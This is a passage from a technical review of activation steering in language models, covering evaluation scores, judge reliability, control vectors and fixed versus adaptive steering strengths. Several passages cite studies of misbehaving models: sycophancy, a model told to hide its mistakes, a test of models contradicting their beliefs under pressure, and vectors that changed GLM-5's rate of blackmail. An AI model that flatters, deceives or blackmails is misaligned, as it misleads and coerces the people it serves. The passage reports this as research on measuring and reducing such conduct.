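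|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination went up whichever way he steered, which looks more like general damage than control. In 12 of the 288 comparisons, all with Llama 3.1 8B, at least one answer was still running after 4,096 tokens, a failure that a one-letter answer can't reveal. Raj had also capped the loss on three multiple-choice ability tests at 3 percentage points, yet accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems, which need written working, fell by 10 points on average. (He used only 64 questions, so most of the individual drops are uncertain.)

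Steering may raise the score of an answer's label rather than its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting. Steering moved the log-probability margin by 4.6 towards the intended answer. They then relabelled the options so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, and kept the same vectors. Steering still moved the margin by 3.0 towards the old letter, while the margin for the intended meaning fell by 0.3, so much of the original gain had come from the letter. On another dataset of moral judgements, the effect mostly followed the meaning. Relabelling the options is an easy way to check for this problem.

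### Combining the scores

A measure of adherence alone rewards broken text. In the carrot table, the loop is closer to "carrot" than the two sensible sentences about carrots are. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, therefore combine three grades from a judge, each 0, 1 or 2, for the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$):

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

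The score is zero if any grade is zero. The fluency grade is meant to stop a model from scoring well with fragments that relate to both the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a reader.

| Response | C | I | F | Ordinary average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that includes the concept | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good answer with an awkward mention of it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
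| Fluent text on the concept, barely on the question | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Good answer without the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| The concept's name in a loop | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

With an ordinary average, a model that ignored the steering would still get two-thirds of the marks. The harmonic mean prevents this, but only if researchers calculate it for each response before averaging, as Yang and colleagues do. If half the responses repeated the concept in a loop and half were good answers without it, all three average grades would be 1. The harmonic mean of those averages would also be 1, even though no response was a good answer that included the concept.

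AxBench covers 500 concepts and two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the best strength and another five to score it. Prompting averaged 0.89. The best steering method, which trains a direction both to detect the concept and to produce it, averaged 0.54. Steering with a difference of averages scored 0.24, and steering with sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.17.

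The overall score is good for ranking, but you can't tell from a low average alone whether to steer more or less. The last two rows of the table both score zero, yet one needs more steering and the other needs less.

It also measures only what the three grades cover. Yang and colleagues added 11 measures of side effects, including knowledge, maths, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Some steering methods beat prompting on the AxBench score, but any method that achieved more of the concept than prompting also had a larger average side effect. That average can hide how the side effects are distributed. A value of 0.05 could mean that all 11 measures got 5 points worse, or that one got 55 points worse and the rest did not change.

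The 11 measures don't include diversity, although *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that more steering consistently made responses less diverse. This loss matters when the responses are used to train a safety classifier, as they were in that paper. A harmonic mean of steering success, coherence and diversity correlated with how well the classifiers worked.

### The judge's own errors

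All of these scores depend on the judge. Macocco and colleagues graded 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and compared their grades with the judge's using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and only 0.46 for following the instruction. In 176 cases the judge gave full marks for instruction-following and the human gave 1. Many of these texts restated the task instead of doing it. For example, a model that was asked to explain a belief explained what the word "belief" means.

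The wording of the judge's task matters too. When Wu and colleagues asked a single question about overall quality, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. Asking for an explanation before the score improved the grading. Macocco and colleagues used a different judge and got closer agreement with humans by asking for the score first. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes a related bias, in which judges give some criteria more weight than others and so score inconsistently.

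Some automatic judges are not good enough to use. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) checked one against three human raters. The judge scored 0.56 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and counts every category equally, and the paper draws no firm conclusions from the judge's grades. The human ratings showed that steering improved factual correction in one model but not in the other.

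A judge that is equally lenient at every strength shifts the whole curve but leaves the best strength about where it was. If the judge's error grows with strength, the apparent best strength moves, as happens with the image preference scores that reward heavy guidance. The human check should therefore include strongly steered outputs as well as typical ones.

### A fair comparison

Comparing two methods at one strength each reveals little about which is better. Suppose method A scores 1.4 for adherence to the concept and loses 0.3 points of fluency, while method B scores 0.9 and loses 0.1. If B would lose 0.5 points of fluency at a score of 1.4, A is better, but if it would lose only 0.2, B is better. The researcher has to test both methods across a range of strengths, plot adherence against side effects, and compare the side effects at the same adherence. Yang and colleagues draw such curves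 for 11 side effects together, and Wu and colleagues plot the concept score against relevance to the instruction. The plot should also include prompting, since it is the easiest alternative.

Settings chosen from a sweep need to be retested on fresh data, because the best of many noisy results is partly lucky. Raj found 24 usable settings, excluding no steering, when he limited the loss of ability to 1 percentage point. On new questions, 23 of them still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit. At a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests. Some of the failures at 1 point may be noise, because he required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, which is hard with about 1,500 questions.

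The new data should also resemble the intended use. Yang and colleagues chose strengths on English prompts, then tested them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. Steering usually still produced the concept, but 11 of 13 methods reduced relevance to the instruction more than they had in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. With a plain difference of averages on the smaller Gemma model, fluency fell by 0.58 points out of 2, compared with 0.26 in English.

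Each prompt needs several samples at every strength, partly to measure diversity. Some loss of diversity is unavoidable, because 20 stories about carrots will resemble one another more than 20 stories about anything. The fair baseline is therefore a prompted model that mentions carrots equally often. Repeated sampling also catches rare failures. If 5% of answers end in a loop, a set of ten samples will contain no loops 60% of the time, while a set of a hundred will contain none less than 1% of the time.

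Measuring over-steering also requires a set of control vectors, especially at high strengths, where almost any push changes something. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction moved the target measure by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. The steering vector moved it by 18 to 34 points more than the random one, so its effect was genuine, but comparing it only with the unsteered model would have misstated the size of that effect.

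Control vectors usually have the same length as the real vector, but vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues adjust each control until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence, about 0.1 nats. In Qwen3-14B, their vector against sycophancy shifted the logits by 4.2 on average. None of the 320 random directions matched it, but the most effective 5% shifted the logits by more than 2.3, over half as much.

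Another control, which looks stricter, randomly swaps the two sides of some of the original text pairs and builds a vector from the result. This shuffled vector can end up close or identical to the real one. If three pairs all have exactly the same difference $d$, swapping one of them gives an average of $d/3$, and rescaling that to the usual length gives $d$, the real vector, again. In the Qwen test, a quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The four that had a larger effect than the real vector all had cosines above 0.8. The real vector's average effect was significant against random directions but not against shuffled vectors, by a threshold fixed in advance. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines next to the result so that readers can see how much of the real vector the controls still contain. Vectors from unrelated contrasts, like those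 that changed GLM-5's rate of blackmail, are a useful addition because they need not share any of the target's training pairs.

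## Choosing a strength, fixed or adaptive

Most activation steering uses one coefficient for every prompt and token. A fixed coefficient is the simplest choice and often a good one, but the developer still has to find the right value.

### A two-step rule for a fixed coefficient

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the coefficient in two steps. The developer first finds an upper limit by raising the coefficient until the output clearly degenerates, for example when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability or the prompt no longer affects the text. Below that limit, the developer picks the coefficient that produces the most target behaviour while keeping quality acceptable, for example by capping the increase in prediction loss.

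This table shows the procedure with invented figures.

| Coefficient | Answers showing the behaviour | Answers that loop or ignore the prompt | Increase in loss on ordinary text (nats) | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0% | 0.01 | 70% |
| 1 | 55% | 0% | 0.04 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 72% | 1% | 0.10 | 68% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 0.19 | 64% |
| 3 | 84% | 35% | 0.55 | 48% |
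| 4 | 61% | 90% | 1.30 | 27% |

At a coefficient of 3, about a third of the answers have broken down, so the first step limits the search to 2 and below. If the budget allows 0.1 nats of extra loss and a 2-point drop in accuracy, the second step gives 1.5. A looser budget of 0.2 nats and 6 points would allow 2, but the returns diminish. Going from 1 to 1.5 raises the behaviour by 17 points and lowers accuracy by only 1, while going from 1.5 to 2 raises the behaviour by 8 points and lowers accuracy by 4.

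Measuring the loss at a small coefficient can help choose the range to sweep. For small coefficients, the loss grows roughly with the square of the coefficient, so a rise of 0.01 nats at a coefficient of 0.5 suggests a rise of 0.1 nats at about $0.5 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 1.6$. This approximation fails at larger coefficients, so the estimate is only a guide.

A steering strength that keeps the model coherent can still damage its other abilities. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt telling it to hide its mistakes, then steered it towards honesty. They picked the settings with the highest honesty scores among those that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. The best constant coefficient scored 89 out of 100 for coherence, against a normal 95, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by about 13 points.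 Anyone who needs the model's knowledge has to set a limit on knowledge loss as well.

The best layer also has to be found by search. The same study tested all 80 layers of Llama with five constant coefficients, or 400 settings for one trait. The best layer in Llama was 26 for honesty and 29 for compassion, while in Qwen3.6-27B it was layer 32 of 64 for both. The researchers suggest that later users can save time by testing only the middle layers on a small set of prompts.

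### Why one coefficient cannot suit every token

In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) asked Mistral 7B in English to name two types of desert biome and steered it towards Italian. With a constant coefficient of 1, it began a good answer, "Due tipi di biomi desertici sono". After those words, almost any sensible continuation is in Italian, so the later tokens need little steering. With a coefficient of 4, the model still used Italian words but no longer made sense.

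The same happens in the earlier nine-letter example. A coefficient of 1 is enough to make an uppercase context continue in lowercase. But after a lowercase context, the same coefficient raises the lowercase share from 90% to 99.7%, nearly removing the alternatives.

The right strength also depends on the behaviour. In the Mistral experiments, a coefficient of 1 was enough for Italian, French and Spanish, but Chinese needed more. Steering towards a formal or informal style raised perplexity even at low settings. Some prompts need no steering at all. For example, a chatbot steered against toxic language may mostly receive requests about recipes and spreadsheets.

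### Letting the input set the strength

Scalena and colleagues set the strength by how much steering would change the next token. At each step, the program computes the next-token probabilities without steering, $p$, and with a strong coefficient of 2, $p'$. It keeps only the tokens in the nucleus of either distribution and uses

$$\alpha = \min\big(\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p'),\ 2\big)$$

Suppose the unsteered model gives "Two" a probability of 90% and "Due" 10%, and strong steering reverses these. The divergence is 1.76 nats, so the coefficient is 1.76. A few words later, the two distributions might be 95% to 5% and 97% to 3%, which gives a coefficient of about 0.006. In the experiments, the coefficient dropped sharply after the first few tokens.

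They compared this adaptive rule with a constant coefficient and with one that declines steadily to zero, tuning both for each behaviour. The task was to write in a given language while also being informal or unsafe. The adaptive rule gave the best trade-off between adherence and perplexity in most cases, though they tested only one model.

The rule's weakness is that a large divergence does not always mean the behaviour is missing. The divergence is also large when strong steering would replace a sensible word with nonsense, and the program then steers hard. The formula also turns nats directly into a coefficient, but one nat does not necessarily call for a coefficient of 1, because the same coefficient steers harder with a longer steering vector.

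#### Staying in the normal range

Strong steering can move hidden states to places they never reach in ordinary use. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the largest coefficient that keeps the state within its normal range. To define that range, the method collects hidden states from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour and reduces them to a few main directions of variation. It then measures distance from the average, adjusting for the spread in each direction, and sets the limit at the distance within which 95% of the collected states fall.

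Suppose, in one dimension, that these states average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so the limit is about 14. A state at 4 is then pushed by 10, and a state at 13 by 1. Even a typical state at 10 is pushed by 4, because the rule moves states to the far edge of the normal range rather than its centre.

The table shows averages over six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, tested on three open-ended datasets. Among answers that lacked the target behaviour, the steering score is the share that steering corrected. A negative score means steering made things worse. MERA is an earlier adaptive method that scales the steering strength by the distance to a classifier's boundary.

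| Method | Steering score, all datasets | Perplexity, all datasets | Steering score, refusal only | Perplexity, refusal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.54 | 4.7 | 0.86 | 5.8 |
| Constant, 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 | 0.84 | 5.1 |
| Constant, 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 | 0.66 | 5.9 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 | −0.22 | 14.5 |

The adaptive method's large overall lead may be overstated, because Vogels and colleagues did not tune the constants. On the refusal dataset, where a constant of 1 happened to work well, the adaptive method was barely more effective and had higher perplexity. It also steered more strongly. In Gemma 2 2B, its average coefficient was 1.5 times the constant on refusal, and 2.6 and 4.1 times the constant on the other two datasets. Part of the gain may therefore come from stronger steering rather than better-placed steering. MERA was also at a disadvantage, because its threshold came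 from a dataset of spam text messages.

#### Detecting the unwanted behaviour

A fairer test comes from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. They train a small classifier at each steered layer to tell hidden states from toxic sentences apart from those of neutral ones. The classifier's output $g$, between 0 and 1, then scales the push at every token. With an ordinary steering vector, the rule is

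$$h \leftarrow h + g(h)\,\lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ is the overall strength. The training data are tiny: 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones to steer towards, and 32 neutral ones to leave alone.

Each method uses the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table shows average toxicity on prompts designed to provoke it.

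| Model | No steering | Constant strength | Strength scaled by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

Within the same budget, the classifier reduced toxicity to 23% to 37% below the level reached with a tuned constant strength. This is good evidence that adaptive strength can help when only some inputs need steering.

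The classifier leaves harmless text alone, but it doesn't weaken the steering where it applies it. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues illustrate this using bananas as a stand-in for toxic content. Constant steering turned a story that began "Once upon a time" into computer code, while steering with the classifier at twice the strength kept it a story about an old man. But on a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the stronger setting removed the bananas and produced "He lives in the file".

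They also tried the method on an image generator, steering it to blur pictures of certain objects. The steering mostly left other pictures alone, but it usually blurred the whole picture instead of just the object.

The method suits behaviours that a classifier can recognise and that most inputs lack. If the aim is to add a cheerful tone to every reply, nearly every token needs steering, so the classifier can rarely switch it off.

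#### Checking whether the examples cover the prompt

A steering vector built from trivia questions may be useless or harmful on a maths problem. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, reduce the strength when a prompt is unlike the examples behind the vector. Their program scores how close the prompt's hidden state is to the example states, then finds the share $r$ of reference prompts that score better. It multiplies the push by

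$$g = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{1-r}{1-p}\Big)$$

With $p = 0.9$, steering has full strength for any prompt within the best-supported 90% of the reference set. It drops to half strength at $r = 0.95$ and to zero when every reference prompt scores better than the given prompt. The program computes $g$ once, at the end of the prompt, and uses it for the whole answer.

A simpler version of the gate uses only the distances to the nearest examples of unwanted behaviour, and it works with other steering methods. The researchers added it to four methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including a plain steering vector, all built from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K's maths problems stayed close to normal. Scores on TruthfulQA itself were 1.8 to 4.5 points lower than with ungated steering. That score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.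 For the researchers' own method, it was 43.0 without steering, 68.1 with ungated steering and 63.6 with the simpler gate.

Switching steering off on unfamiliar prompts is risky, because the unwanted behaviour may occur there too. The honesty vector in the Llama 3.3 70B experiments came from 50 scenarios about admitting mistakes, but constant steering with it also raised honesty on MASK, a separate test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, from 53.6% to 77.1%. A gate based on similarity to those 50 scenarios might have weakened the steering on MASK. Dalili and colleagues' safeguard is sensible for style or helpfulness, but riskier for a vector meant to reduce deception wherever it appears.

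### When to steer

Steering strength can also vary by position in the text. Guidance schedules for image generators similarly vary the weight across denoising steps, because the same weight does more harm at some steps than at others.

#### Only the first tokens

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) start steering at the last token of the prompt and stop after one or five tokens. The effect can continue after steering stops because later tokens depend on the altered hidden state, through attention, and on the text the model has already written. In one example, steering a single token made a model begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry", and it completed the refusal without further steering.

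They also prove, for a single attention head with all other states held fixed, that changing one existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. The match becomes harder to maintain as the prompt gets longer. A related result says how much harder to push when steering fewer tokens. If $a_i$ is the attention that a later token pays to token $i$, then steering a set of tokens $S$ with strength $\lambda$ has roughly the same effect as steering only token $j$ with strength

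$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

Suppose that five steered tokens together receive 30% of the attention and the last prompt token receives 10%. A strength of 0.1 on all five then corresponds to a strength of 0.3 on the last prompt token alone. This formula matches attention rather than behaviour, and a perfect match to constant steering could also reproduce the damage that constant steering causes.

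The tests covered four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting a maths answer. For OLMo 3 7B, each steering length was compared at the strength that gave the best control while keeping at least 80% of the model's normal ability. Short steering kept most of the effect of constant steering and preserved more ability. It even changed the format of final answers that came after long reasoning. Constant, declining and adaptive strengths sometimes gave more control, but none was consistently better at both controlling the model and preserving its ability.

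Zhu and Zhu tuned these constants only roughly, trying four strengths, each ten times the one before. If the best constant lay between 0.1 and 1, they would have missed it.

Scalena and colleagues had less success with the same idea. Steering only the first step worked for safe and formal answers, which their model gave anyway, but mostly failed otherwise. When they steered towards Italian, the model began with "Due", the Italian for "two", but continued in English, writing "Due to the arid climate". A refusal tends to continue once it has begun, but one ambiguous word does not commit a model to a language. The two studies also used different models and vectors, so a developer would have to test brief steering on each new behaviour.

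Steering the prompt seems to matter more than the prompt's length would suggest. In the Llama 3.3 70B experiments, a constant push on every token, including the prompt, gave an honesty score of 75. The same push on the response alone gave 38, and no steering gave 24. This is probably because steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before the model starts to answer.

#### Only tokens that fall short

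The two new methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* leave a token alone if its hidden state already points far enough towards the target. Let $\rho$ be the amount of the target direction in the state and $m$ the boundary that a classifier draws between honest and dishonest text. If $\rho < m$, the target method moves the state to a fixed value on the honest side, while the mirror method adds

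$$2\alpha\,(m - \rho)$$

With $m = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the mirror method moves a state at 2 to 8 and a state at 4.5 to 5.5. It leaves a state at 6 unchanged.

The table compares both methods with the tuned constant on Llama 3.3 70B. Scores are out of 100, and the unsteered model's MMLU accuracy is 82.2%.

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
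| Constant | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

The mirror method preserves the most knowledge but also changes the behaviour least, so part of its advantage comes from steering less. The target method did worse than the constant strength on MMLU when steering towards honesty, because its signal was unreliable. In Llama, ordinary text such as exam questions often falls on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method steered tokens that had nothing wrong with them.

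On Qwen3.6-27B, the constant scored much higher on honesty than either alternative (80, against 66 and 54), with about the same coherence. But all three methods scored best on honesty at the strongest setting tested, so a wider sweep might have changed the order.

Selective steering had its clearest advantage in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassionate replies from Llama, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with constant steering but stayed stable with the mirror method.

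### What adaptive steering adds in cost and settings

Adaptive methods promise to save tuning, but most replace one setting with several.

| Method | Extra data | Settings besides the layer | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | None | Strong coefficient, cap, size of the nucleus | About three model runs per token instead of one |
| Vogels and colleagues | None beyond the examples for the vector | Distance limit, number of directions kept, threshold for choosing layers | A short formula at each steered layer |
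| Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues | Neutral sentences | Overall strength, number of directions kept, threshold for choosing layers | About $2d$ operations per token and layer, for a state of $d$ numbers |
| Dalili and colleagues | Reference prompts | Six, including $p$ and the total distance to move | 32% slower, or 7% in a reduced version |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | None beyond the examples for the vector | One coefficient | No measurable slowdown |
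| Zhu and Zhu | None | Strength, number of tokens | Less than constant steering |

Some of these settings may rarely need changing. Vogels and colleagues used the same three values throughout. Dalili and colleagues' method lost 1.8 points on TruthfulQA when reduced to a quarter of the examples and fewer steps.

A tuned constant is a sensible place to start, with brief steering next because it needs no new data. A classifier is worth adding when the unwanted behaviour is rare and easy to recognise.

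### Alternatives to a stronger push

When no coefficient gives enough of the behaviour within the budget, steering harder is usually a mistake. The obvious alternative is prompting, which beat the steering methods by a wide margin on the main AxBench score. Prompting is weaker when the request goes against a model's habits. In Zhu and Zhu's tests, prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting a maths answer in a box, which models tend to do anyway, but steering worked better for getting the answer in plain text.

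A prompt and mild steering can also work together. Braun and colleagues found that adding a prompt let them produce a similar shift in sentiment with a third of the coefficient. Tilting suggests why. Suppose the target words have a probability of 5% and the developer wants 90%. Steering alone requires a logit bias of 5.1 and moves the distribution by 2.4 nats. If a prompt first raises the probability to 50%, steering requires a bias of 2.2 and moves the prompted distribution by only 0.37 nats.

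When unwanted behaviour comes from fine-tuning, developers can steer the model during training, as Anthropic tried with its persona vectors. Suppose fitting the training data requires the hidden state to move 3 units towards flattery. If the vector supplies those 3 units during training, the weights need to change little in that direction. Once the developers remove the vector, most of the flattery disappears, and the model runs without steering that could disturb its other abilities.

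In one test, a model steered at inference time had 37% accuracy on newly taught facts, compared with 79% for a model steered during training. However, steering during training also has a strength to tune, and it requires control over the training run. Developers must know in advance which trait to guard against, and operators can't adjust the effect once the model is in use.
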